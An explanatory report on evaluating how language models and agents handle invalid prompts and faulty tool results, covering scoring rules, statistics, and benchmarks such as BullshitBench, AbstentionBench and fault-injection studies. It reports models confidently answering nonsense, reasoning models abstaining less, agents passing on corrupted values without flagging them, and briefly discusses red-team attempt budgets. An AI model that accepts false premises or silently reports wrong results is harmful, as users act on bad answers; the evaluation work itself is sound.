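| Silent | The model gives a wrong result without a warning | A correct rejection can also arrive with a success code, so someone has to read the text |
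| Hindering | An error message or explanation names the wrong problem | A model's explanation can be partly right |

An error code in the 400s that identifies the real defect is a correct rejection, even though the model may never have received the request. If the code or message indicates a different problem, the outcome is Hindering, just as it is when a model's response attributes the missing rows to a password.

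The scale omits several common outcomes. Refusals and empty replies are not quite Aborts, since nothing has crashed, but they leave the user without a result. Partial refusals, recoveries and false alarms on valid controls also need their own classes. A class for failures of the test itself is also useful, for example when the software cannot read a judge's verdict. UK AISI labels these failures separately so that a broken judge does not count against the model.

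Each reply should go into exactly one class, so the tester needs a rule for borderline cases. For example, a streamed reply might show "57,862" before the connection drops. If the application displays text as it arrives, the employee has already seen the wrong total and may use it, so the reply could reasonably count as a silent failure. It could reasonably count as an Abort if the application waits for the complete reply, because the employee then sees only an error.

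The CRASH grades are also a poor measure of harm. The Princeton University researchers point out that one agent may fail by returning a result in the wrong format and another by deleting a company's main database. Both failures could receive a Silent grade. For agents that can take actions, testers should record the damage separately.

### Repeats and sampling error

Ballista could usually reproduce a failure by repeating the same call. Language models are less consistent because they normally choose each token partly at random. The temperature setting controls this randomness, but even setting it to zero does not remove all variation. The International Network attributes some of what remains to how hosts batch requests.

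In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent the same prompts 20 or 30 times to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and to a local copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature zero, the number of different answers was about 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for Llama, which would be roughly seven and three different answers in 30 runs. The measure counts any change in wording, so it exaggerates how often the meaning changed. Llama also ran one request at a time with fixed random seeds, so the gap may be due more to the serving conditions than to the models.

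Repeated runs can reveal differences that an average failure rate would hide. Suppose two models each fail silently on 20 of 100 files in every run. The first fails on the same 20 files each time, so the company could add a check for whatever those files have in common. The second fails on a different 20 each time, so its failures are much harder to guard against. The Princeton University researchers therefore argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, and they used five runs per task in their study of 14 models. In their view, NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

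The tester also has to decide how to combine the repeats. If a model rejects a file correctly in three runs out of five and fails silently in two, its average is 60%. It would pass under a majority vote but fail under a rule that every run must succeed. The average best estimates the share of requests that will go wrong. The strict rule makes more sense if a single silent failure would do serious harm.

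Even a large difference between models can be due to chance. Suppose a model correctly rejects 91 of 100 invalid inputs. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for its true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.91), n is the number of inputs (100) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 84% to 95%. The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model has no silent failures in 100 inputs, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the model were certain never to fail silently. The Wilson interval has an upper limit of 3.7%. About 1,000 inputs without a silent failure would bring that limit below 0.4%.

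The calculation assumes 100 independent inputs. If the tester sent 20 files five times each, the results for each file will tend to be similar, and the real uncertainty is larger. With a correlation of 0.75 between runs of the same file, the 100 results carry about as much information as 25 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 74% to 97%. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST recommends statistical models that account for differences in difficulty between questions, and demonstrates them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks.

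When both models receive the same inputs, the tester should look at the inputs on which their results differ, because the two success rates alone don't show how easily chance could produce the gap. Suppose A handles 91 of 100 files correctly and B handles 84. If A alone succeeded on eight files and B alone on one, two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time. If A alone succeeded on 15 and B alone on eight, the difference is still seven files, but two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 21% of the time.

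### Attempt budgets for adversarial inputs

An attacker can keep trying, so a low failure rate per attempt may offer little protection. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For ten attempts it is just under 10%. If one team reports breaking model A in 63% of cases and another reports breaking model B in 10%, the two models could be equally vulnerable, because the first team may have made ten times as many attempts per case.

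The formula can be wrong when attempts are not independent. If 1% of prompts always work and the rest never do, sending the same prompt 100 times is no more effective than sending it once. Real attackers also learn from failed attempts and reword their prompts, so their chances may rise faster than the formula predicts. Success rates are comparable only if the testers made the same kind of effort, including the number of attempts, time spent and tools used. Reporting the success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts makes comparisons easier.

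The judge's false alarms add up in the same way. Microsoft explains that PyRIT ends a multi-turn attack as soon as the judge marks it as successful. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as successes, independently each time, a model that never fails would still appear to fail in 63% of attacks that allow 100 replies. A person should therefore check the apparent successes, which are usually few enough to read.

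### Which requests belong in the denominator

Suppose the comparison of A and B on 1,000 damaged files gives these results:

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rejection | 600 | 780 |
| Silent failure | 100 | 220 |
| Server error | 300 | 0 |
| Correct rejections if the tester drops server errors | 600 of 700 (85.7%) | 780 of 1,000 (78%) |
| Correct rejections if server errors count as failures | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 780 of 1,000 (78%) |

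A scores higher under one rule and B under the other. Dropping the errors measures how often the model recognises a damaged file when it replies, while counting them measures how often the service gives a customer a useful rejection. A company that will be affected by the errors should normally count them, much as NIST includes failed photographs in its accuracy figures for face recognition.

A third company might care only about silent failures, because its software can pass server errors to an employee. It would prefer A, which fails silently on 10% of the files compared with 22% for B.

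Even the question about the model can't be answered with certainty here, because nobody knows how A would have handled the other 300 files. Its correct rejection rate on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. To match B, A would have to correctly reject 180 of those 300, or 60%. That seems likely if the errors were random, since A correctly rejected 85.7% of the rest. It is much less certain if the errors came from the largest files, which may also be the hardest. To investigate, the tester can resend the failed files together with their valid controls. If the same files fail again and the controls do not, the defect in the files is probably causing the errors.

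Researchers do not agree on how to handle runs that end in errors or refusals. Nicholson excluded them from the study of repeated prompts, and neither the methods nor the results section gives the number excluded. Excluding them is understandable in a study of how much the wording of answers varies. But if a model answers a prompt 29 times and refuses once, excluding the refusal removes what is probably the most important difference in the set.

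In *SLO-Guard*, Lysenstøen (2026) took the opposite approach when searching for good settings for vLLM, a program that runs language models. He scored each group of settings by its goodput, the rate of output from requests that met the speed targets, and gave crashes a score of zero. He also recorded whether each crash happened at startup, on the first test request or under load. None of the 150 trials in the main comparison crashed, so the rule made no difference to it. The rule is still sensible because without it, settings that crash half the time could look the best.

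The International Network's guide gives detailed advice on sampling and judges, but no rule for whether to include server errors in the denominator. In practice, the testing software's default settings may determine whether they are included.

### Retries, refusals and substitute models

UK AISI gives an example with four test items in Inspect. The model answers one correctly and one incorrectly, the third ends in an error, and the judge returns an unreadable verdict on the fourth. If the run continues after the error, Inspect reports an accuracy of one out of two, or 50%. If the error occurred while the model was still working, Inspect's "score_on_error" option can grade whatever the model had produced by then. If Inspect grades this as incorrect, the accuracy becomes one out of three.

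However, UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that Inspect by default stops the run at the first item that ends in an error, unless the tester allows a certain number or share of errors. This helps testers find bugs in a test but is awkward when the test provokes errors on purpose. If the tester only switches off the stopping rule, the score leaves out the errors, which would put A ahead in the example above.

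Many errors never reach this stage because the software retries the request first. Suppose every request to model A has a 30% chance of a server error, regardless of the file. After three retries, the limit Nicholson used for temporary errors, only 0.8% of requests (0.3⁴) would still have failed. With unlimited retries, none would, and A's correct rejection rate would be about 85.7%, the same as if the errors were dropped.

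By default, UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* retries requests to the model without limit and sets no timeout. This is convenient for measuring what a model knows, but in a failure test it could make a service that fails 30% of the time look slow and perfectly reliable. If a particular file always crashes the server and Inspect treats the error as temporary, the request may never finish. A failure test should therefore set a deadline and record the result of the first attempt separately from the final result.

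Inspect can also repeat a whole test item after an error, though not by default. UK AISI warns that this can bias the results, because the inputs that trigger errors get more chances to succeed. It advises testers to check whether results for the repeated items differ significantly from the rest.

Refusals cause a similar problem. Inspect normally treats a refusal as an ordinary reply and scores it, typically as zero. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* notes that this zero is indistinguishable from a failure at the task. A tester can treat refusals as errors instead, but this may remove them from the denominator. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 valid requests correctly, gets ten wrong and refuses ten. Its accuracy is 80% if the refusals count and 88.9% if they don't. Neither figure shows how often the model refused, so the tester should report refusals separately.

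Another option is to send a refused request to a different model. In Inspect, a test of Claude Fable 5 can fall back on Claude Opus 4.8 when a safety classifier declines a request. Customers may use the service this way, but the scores then no longer measure Claude Fable 5 alone. Inspect records which model produced each reply, and testers comparing models should check that record before adding up the scores.

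Repeated runs can hide missing results too. If an item is run twice, and one reply is correct but the judge fails to score the other, Inspect's default average for the item is 100% and its summary lists no unscored items. The failed judgement remains in the detailed log, so counts of failures should come from the individual runs.

### What to report

The most useful result is a table of reply counts by model and outcome class, with invalid inputs and valid controls counted separately. Readers who disagree with the tester's denominator can then calculate their own rate. The table should include requests the tester excluded, with the reason, and show outcomes before and after retries.

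The International Network also recommends keeping full logs of the models' replies and the judge's verdicts, and recording the model version, host, settings and exact version of the test code. Before the main run, it advises testers to compare a small set of results with the developer's published scores. A large gap may mean the host is running the model badly or the test has a bug. Testers who plan to repeat the comparison will need some inputs that stay the same each time.

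Publishing every reply helps other researchers check the classifications, but future models may then train on the inputs and learn to recognise them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the replies to some inputs and keep the rest private.

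## Tests with malformed and nonsensical prompts

The simplest way to compare models on invalid input is to send each one the same broken prompts, without files or tools, and grade the replies. Some prompts are broken in form, like a string of random letters, but most published results concern prompts that are broken in meaning, like a well-written question with no sensible answer.

### Prompts with broken form

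LatticeFlow AI's malformed-input test uses six kinds of degenerate content. Under this test, a system fails safely if it keeps working, replies coherently and doesn't act on a request the user never made. For example, the assistant should ask what a customer meant if they mash the keyboard, but if they paste a page of HTML with a real question in the middle, it should answer the question. A judge model labels each reply as graceful, off-target (the noise distracted the assistant, or it took up a request nobody made) or broken (an error, an empty reply or garbled text).

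The judge doesn't assess whether the reply is true. If the question buried in the HTML is about baggage fees and the assistant answers with a made-up fee, the reply still counts as graceful. A high score therefore doesn't rule out silent failures.

The test also counts every request that produces no model output as a failure, even if the endpoint correctly rejected an empty message with a 400 error that included the reason. A host that checks its inputs strictly could therefore look less reliable than one that passes empty messages on to the model.

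*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), a benchmark of needlessly long replies, warns that providers handle very short or empty inputs differently. It recommends sending a visible placeholder instead, such as the word EMPTY in angle brackets, so that the test measures the model and not the software in front of it. This is sensible for comparing models, but a company that wants to know what its customers will experience should send a real blank message, as its customers will.

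LatticeFlow AI describes its method but gives no results for particular models. Scores from different customers would also be hard to compare, because the tool generates all the prompts from a description of the customer's product, except for the gibberish and the noise made of emoji and invisible characters, which are the same for everyone. A customer such as an airline could still use its own set of prompts to compare several models.

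### Valid requests in an altered form

ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT help desks, has published a larger comparison with detailed results. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on summarising support cases, summarising chats, answering questions from documents and extracting details into a form. They had GPT-4.1 write realistic cases and chats based on 420 IT problems, such as a security service blocking file synchronisation.

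They then changed the prompt's spelling, punctuation, tone, section order or output format, one at a time. They also translated whole prompts, or gave the model material in one language and asked for a reply in another.

A judge compared the reply to each original prompt with the reply to its altered version. If the content differs noticeably in 50 of 100 pairs of replies, and at least one quality rating also changes in 15 of those 50, the robustness score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.85, or 85 out of 100. As a baseline, Bogavelli and colleagues also sent each original prompt twice.

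| Change to the prompt | Average score of the 11 models |
|---|---|
| None (the same prompt twice) | 94.3 |
| Spelling, punctuation, tone and similar edits | 85.5 |
| Output format | 84.0 |
| Input and output in different languages | 82.1 |
| Whole prompt translated | 79.2 |
| Order of the prompt's sections | 76.3 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, 91.0, and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest, 69.5. Ministral 3 8B, a small model, came third with an average of 89.4 but scored only 58.0 when it had to reply in YAML, a text format for structured data. Gemma 3 12B produced no valid XML, another such format. GPT OSS 120B's score for reordered prompts had a standard deviation of about 21 points across five runs, so a single run could have been very misleading.

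However, nearly all of these altered prompts are still valid. The correct summary of a support case doesn't change when the case contains misspellings. The score therefore measures consistency, not whether a model recognises invalid input. A model would get full marks for giving the same invented answer to both versions of a question, and would lose marks if its answer improved, because the score penalises any change in quality. The altered prompts would make good valid controls in a test of whether models reject invalid input, if someone also counted how often each model wrongly rejected them.

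GPT-4.1's second place, with 90.2, also deserves some caution, since GPT-4.1 wrote the test material and acted as the judge.

### BullshitBench: questions that make no sense

Peter Gostev works for Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) argued that rising benchmark scores leave out important parts of judgement, including the ability to reject an invalid premise. His BullshitBench tests that ability. Version 2 has 100 questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use real terminology and 13 techniques for making nonsense look legitimate.

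The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) includes a question about how a company's switch from tabs to spaces in its code will affect customer retention over the next two quarters. Tabs and spaces are two ways of indenting lines of code, and customers never see which one is used. The replies below are invented to illustrate the three classes.

| Class | Points | Example of a reply |
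|---|---|---|
| Green: clear pushback | 2 | "Indentation doesn't change what your customers see, so there is no effect to forecast." |
| Amber: partial recognition | 1 | "The connection is doubtful, but tidier code might raise retention by about 1%." |
| Red: accepted nonsense | 0 | "Expect a small dip in the first quarter and a recovery in the second." |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade every reply independently, and the final score is the mean of their grades. The main figure for each model is its share of green replies. Arena's undated write-up covers 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, and includes models up to GPT-5.4. The Decoder added figures for GPT-5.5 on 25 April 2026.

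| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent beta) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | about 35% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

With 100 prompts, the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could easily be chance, but the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and either of them could not. Arena's account of the ranking also mistakenly puts Claude models in the top 11 places, down to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 74%, which is impossible if Qwen 3.5 scored 78%. The exact order just below the top is therefore uncertain. Developers have released newer models since these tests, so the table shows results as of early 2026.

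According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored 43%.

### Is BullshitBench fair?

The three judges come from companies whose models are in the ranking, so they might favour their own. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique, checked this on 8,000 graded replies. The GPT judge gave OpenAI's models 0.26 points more than the average of the other two judges, which adds about 0.09 points to OpenAI's score on the two-point scale. The Claude judge gave Anthropic's models slightly lower scores than the other judges did. Judge favouritism therefore doesn't explain Claude's lead, and may have made it look slightly smaller.

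A more serious problem is that the judges often disagree. Arena says they agree roughly 80% of the time, but Ashita Orbis found that they were not unanimous on 30% of replies. The Gemini judge used the middle class for only 5% of its grades, compared with 22% for Claude and 19% for GPT. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.664, just below the usual minimum of 0.667. Disagreement on this scale matters little for a 40-point gap but is another reason to ignore small gaps.

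Another objection is that Arena has published all the questions, so a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably didn't get its score this way, since its training must have ended before it could serve as a judge for version 2. Later models' scores are harder to trust. A tester could write new questions with the same 13 techniques, keep them private and see whether models score similarly on them.

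Ashita Orbis mainly objects that the grading treats some helpful replies as failures. The judges are instructed to give zero to a model that reinterprets the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers. In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "Fiduciary Intensity" was not a standard legal term, but offered a definition and built a scoring system for board resolutions around it. All three judges gave it zero, the same score as a model that noticed nothing.

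That grade seems harsh, because the reply includes a statement that the term is not standard. It resembles the "partial refusal" that Shi and colleagues described, and amber would have been a fairer grade. But such cases are too rare to change the ranking much. Ashita Orbis searched the failed replies for explicit phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194 of 3,242, or 6%. Moving these to amber would raise OpenAI's average from 0.769 to 0.782 and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364. A wider search, which included words such as "metaphor", matched about a quarter of the failed replies, but the added words were more common in failed replies than in good ones, so they are poor evidence that a model detected the problem. A person reading the replies might find more cases than a phrase search.

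The benchmark's description partly answers the complaint, since it states that a model should "detect nonsense, call it out clearly, and avoid confidently continuing", which requires more than noticing the problem. Ashita Orbis accepts this aim as defensible, because someone who asks about a made-up medical concept and receives a treatment plan is in danger whether or not the model noticed the problem. The complaint is really about Arena's charts, which call the result a "detection rate".

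One solution is to score whether a model detects a flaw separately from how well it handles it. *RPCBench* (2026), which uses flawed requests for recommendations, first records whether the reply detects the flaw, then grades the handling from 0 to 2. For example, a shopper might ask for a product with a feature that the catalogue doesn't record. A model that points this out and suggests the nearest alternative could score well on both measures.

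The most important weakness is that all 100 questions are nonsense, with no valid controls, so Claude's lead could in principle come partly from a general readiness to object. Ashita Orbis doesn't include adding controls among the proposed changes. A suitable control might ask how a shorter checkout process would affect customer retention. Without such questions, the benchmark shows which models reject nonsense most often, but not which are best at distinguishing it from valid questions.

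### AbstentionBench: unanswerable questions with controls

*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2025), included such controls. It tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, which together contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some of these rest on a false premise, others have no known answer, and many leave out a fact that the answer depends on. For example, someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight.

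For mathematics and science, the team made ordinary problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. For example, "Tom has three boxes of 12 pencils. How many pencils does he have?" would become "How many pencils does he have?" The full problem stays in the test as the control.

The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, so the models' main fault was answering questions they should have declined. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best average recall. Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details.

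Abstention here is a looser standard than a green reply in BullshitBench, because it includes expressing uncertainty, adding a caveat or answering only part of the question. A reply that the switch to spaces would "probably" raise retention, though "it is hard to be sure", might count as an abstention here and a failure in BullshitBench. The judge was a small Llama model whose verdicts matched human labels 88% of the time.

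Bigger models tended to do better in Arena, but Kirichenko and colleagues saw almost no improvement between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The Llama comparison is better evidence about size alone, because the models in Arena came from many companies and differed in training as well as size.

Some of AbstentionBench's labels also go out of date. Kirichenko and colleagues treated a question about current events as unanswerable if its answer had changed since the most recent cut-off for the models' training data. A newer model's training data might include the new answer, in which case the model should give it. Anyone who reuses the benchmark has to recheck these labels.

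Researchers still use this prompt set. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) tested models on a sample of 8,220 of its prompts, 44.7% of them unanswerable. The study also trained its own model to write "I don't know" in a fixed form, so that software could recognise an abstention without a judge. Testers of third-party models can't retrain them this way.

### Why more reasoning can make rejection worse

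Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before their final answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained from answering bad questions 24% less on average, even though the intermediate steps gave them more opportunity to notice the problem. The drop occurred even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on.

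Giving one of these models, s1.1, more room to reason made its answers to valid mathematics questions more accurate, but it became no better at abstaining on the unanswerable questions, and sometimes became worse. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Several later tests had similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models on answerable and unanswerable questions. Their reasoning was at least as long on the unanswerable questions as on the answerable ones, and they abstained less well than versions of the same models without reasoning training. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models on instructions for robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings.

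The evidence from BullshitBench is weaker. Arena says that longer reasoning made most model families outside Anthropic worse at detecting nonsense. Ashita Orbis compared 25 models with and without extra reasoning and found that 11 did worse with it, eight did better and six showed no clear difference. The average changes were mostly small. OpenAI's models, for example, lost an average of 0.09 points out of two.

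Ashita Orbis blames the grading for these losses. Reasoning made models other than Claude write longer replies, and the judges are told to penalise replies that give more space to the answer than to the objection. But a model may also write a long reply because it has accepted the question. Without extra reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro opened its reply to one legal question with "There is zero attributable elasticity" and got full marks. With extra reasoning, it called the same prompt "a magnificent question", built an answer from psychological theories and got zero. Ashita Orbis thinks the second reply shows deeper understanding, but a lawyer who read it would probably conclude that the question made sense.

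The length penalty in BullshitBench may exaggerate how much worse the reasoning models do, but it can't be the whole explanation. AbstentionBench has no such penalty and counts a long reply with a clear caveat as an abstention, and the reasoning models still did worse on it.

A more likely cause is the way developers train these models. Reasoning training often rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. If every training problem has a solution, training never rewards the model for saying that there isn't one. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developer released a copy after each stage of training, and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded checkable answers. Arena similarly suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, which would also explain why the effect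 varies between companies. Extra reasoning slightly improved the average score of Anthropic's models on BullshitBench, so reasoning does not seem to be inevitably harmful.

The models often seem to detect the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the written reasoning than in the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to reflect this in their responses. An application could in theory search the reasoning for expressions of doubt, but this would cause false alarms because some models routinely produce them even on good questions. When the AbstentionBench judge was given the reasoning as well as the answer, its precision fell.

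Kirichenko and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, a system prompt (a standing instruction sent with every request) that describes when a model should not answer. With it, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, without much loss of precision. They doubt that the prompt fixes the underlying weakness, but a company choosing a model should probably test each candidate with one, since it would be foolish to launch without it.

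### From a wrong reply to a wrong action

A single reply doesn't show what a model would do next. In LatticeFlow AI's keyboard-mashing example, the assistant only asks for a booking reference, so the customer can still explain that they don't want to cancel anything. An assistant that already had the reference and access to the booking system might cancel the flight.

A model that answers a question about how tabs and spaces affect customer retention might detect the problem if it had to calculate the effect, because the sales records would contain nothing about indentation. It might instead use an unrelated column and report a number. A poor score on single prompts could therefore overstate or understate the harm in a product that lets the model take actions.

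*The Yes-Man Syndrome* comes closer to testing actions. It tested six models that can interpret images on 6,069 examples, each pairing a picture with an instruction for a robot. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the picture, but only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to more than one object. A robot that followed such a model might throw away the wrong cup when there are two. But the test grades only the model's response to the picture, so it can't show whether a robot sent to fetch a missing cup would search for it, ask for help or falsely report delivering it.

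## Tests that feed agents faulty tool results

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools that the harness runs for it. If the sales office's assistant could look up orders, email customers and file the monthly report, it could email a customer incorrect information from a lookup before any employee had read it.

Testers study this with fault injection, deliberately introducing an error at a chosen point. They put a layer of software between the model and its tools. When the model calls a tool to get the order total, the layer can run the tool and return the true answer, 94,310. It can also change the answer to 61,300, or return a timeout error without running the tool. The model receives only text, which doesn't directly show whether a result is real or fake. The method suits third-party models because testers own the tools and don't need access to the host's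 software.

### Four faults, one at a time

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested agents on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark whose tools are small programs that run on the tester's own computer. The tasks, such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel, typically consisted of five user messages. Tools could fail in four ways: they could time out, disappear, reject a call as if someone had renamed one of their parameters, or return a corrupted value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item.

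Each faulted trial had exactly one fault, usually early in the task. The fault changed only what the agent read, so the underlying records stayed correct. The agents could make at most 15 tool calls, and their standing instructions were to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly.

The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Each model completed 240 trials, which covered four faults and a clean condition, with everything run twice. The Claude pair together completed another 480 trials with an extra instruction, for a total of 1,920.

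Kraishan applied the missing-tool and renamed-parameter faults to a tool that the task should require, but the agents called that tool in only 71% and 74% of those trials, respectively, so some faults never occurred. Dropping the trials without a fault left 1,694. This is reasonable, since an agent can't recover from a fault it never encountered, but the remaining trials aren't quite a random sample because they are the ones in which the agent chose to use the affected tool.

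### How the study defines recovery

A weak model might not reach the intended end state even when every tool works. Kraishan therefore compares each faulted run with a clean run by the same model on the same task. The benchmark's programs store their state in named fields, such as an account balance or a list of bookings. If S is the end state of the faulted run and C is that of the clean run, their agreement is:

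A(S, C) = (number of fields in C that have the same value in S) ÷ (number of fields in C)

The agent has recovered only if A = 1. If four of five fields match, A is 0.8 and the trial counts as a failure to recover.

This avoids attributing a failure to the fault when the model couldn't have done the task anyway. But an agent can be scored as "recovered" without doing the task correctly. For example, it gets full marks if it books the wrong flight in both runs.

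The reference run is also unreliable, because two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The rate was 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended thinking but 41.7% for three of the other models. A recovery rate of 60% is therefore close to the best this measure can give, even though it looks poor next to 100%.

### Detection and recovery

A judge model assessed whether the agent had treated a tool result as a problem. Its input was one tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, with no indication of whether there was a fault.

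| Fault | Treated as a problem | Same end state as a clean run | Same tool at least three times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | Not measured | About 0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.9 |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.6 |

The agents detected 91.3% of explicit errors, the three types of fault that produce an error message, but only 58.8% of corrupted values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked. Subtracting this false alarm rate from each detection rate, as Youden's J does, gives 64.5 points for explicit errors and 32 for corrupted values. The 95% interval for the corrupted-value detection rate is wide, from about 46% to 71%, but even its upper end is far below the rate for explicit errors.

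The three explicit errors call for different responses, but the agents detected them almost equally often. Kraishan concludes that agents react more to the presence of an error message than to the content of a result. That seems right, because spotting a corrupted value requires some idea of what the value should be, for example that a car's fuel level can't exceed the size of its tank.

Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Kraishan says this is because retrying cannot bring back a lost tool, but according to the description of the method, later calls behave normally. The effects of the other three faults were too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

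The agents missed many corrupted values but recovered as often as they did after a timeout, probably because recovery measures what the agent did to the records, not what it told the user. If an employee asks for the total and the agent wrongly answers 61,300, the trial can still count as a recovery because the records are untouched.

Detecting a fault didn't guarantee recovery either. Among trials with the same type of fault, agents recovered somewhat more often when they had detected it, but this link became weaker and statistically uncertain once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running. The overall recovery rates were nearly equal (55.6% with detection and 55.7% without), but comparing them is misleading because corrupted values were both the hardest fault to detect and one of the easiest to recover from.

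After a fault, the agents often called the same tool again, but they rarely got stuck in a loop. At most 1.8% of trials had three identical calls in a row. In the other trials, the agents changed something in their requests.

### Reasoning models and a prompt to check results

On the same tasks and faults, the reasoning models' detection rate was 9.3 percentage points lower than that of their non-reasoning counterparts. They changed their next action (which Kraishan calls replanning) 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally often. These results resemble Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning models abstain less often on unanswerable questions.

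The evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. Qwen had the largest gap in detection, 16.6 points. The Claude gap was 6.2 points and could not be distinguished from noise under a different statistical model. The DeepSeek gap was not significant, and DeepSeek R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. The measure may also be flawed, because an agent that notices a fault but doesn't mention it counts as having missed it. A reasoning model may work out that a value is wrong and try something else without saying so, which would show up as less detection and more replanning.

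The judge also adds some error. Kraishan labelled 100 trials by hand, and on the 92 that the judge also labelled, the two agreed 85.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.69. An earlier scheme for separating agents that acknowledged a problem from those that explained it away had a kappa of only 0.47, so none of the conclusions use it. The study had one human coder and three pairs of models, so the contrast between explicit errors and corrupted values is much better supported than any conclusion about reasoning.

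In the extra trials, instructing the Claude models to check after every tool call whether the result was what they expected did not clearly improve detection. The detection rate rose by 0.6 points without extended thinking and 2.5 points with it, both within the range of chance. For corrupted values, it fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

Sun and colleagues found in 2024 that a short warning did help models detect silent errors. But their models only had to accept or reject a single result, whereas Kraishan's agents had to notice the error during a longer job. Kraishan tried one sentence on one family of models, so other wording could still work.

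### Whether recovery is possible at all

Retrying a failed tool helps only if the tool will soon work again. A test that breaks tools at random can reward agents that retry everything, because they look skilful whenever the faults happen to clear. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets in advance whether retrying can work. In one scenario, the original tool remains usable and retrying can succeed. In another, a tool is blocked for the whole task and the agent has to switch to an equivalent. In the last, every way to complete the task is blocked and the agent should stop and ask for help.

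On top of these scenarios, Chen and colleagues gave each call to an unblocked tool a 40% chance of a random fault, up to five per task. They tested seven models on ten sets of customer service and function-calling tasks. Success rates fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. The one exception was on a set of only 50 tasks and was probably due to chance.

The fault rate was deliberately severe. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, completed about 64% of one set of retail tasks with no faults added, 22% at that fault rate, and 53% when only 5% of calls could fail.

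The impossible scenario is the most interesting one for safety, but Chen and colleagues used it in training and left it out of their results. The benchmarks they built on give credit only for completing a task, so an agent that correctly gave up would score zero.

ToolMaze, a benchmark that Zhu and colleagues published in 2026, includes explicit and silent faults, and each kind can be temporary or permanent. According to Kraishan, its main finding is that silent faults reduce recovery the most. Dip and colleagues ran seven open models on ToolMaze with a checklist in the prompt. The models succeeded on 55.5% of tasks without faults, 38.3% with explicit errors and 23.2% with silent ones.

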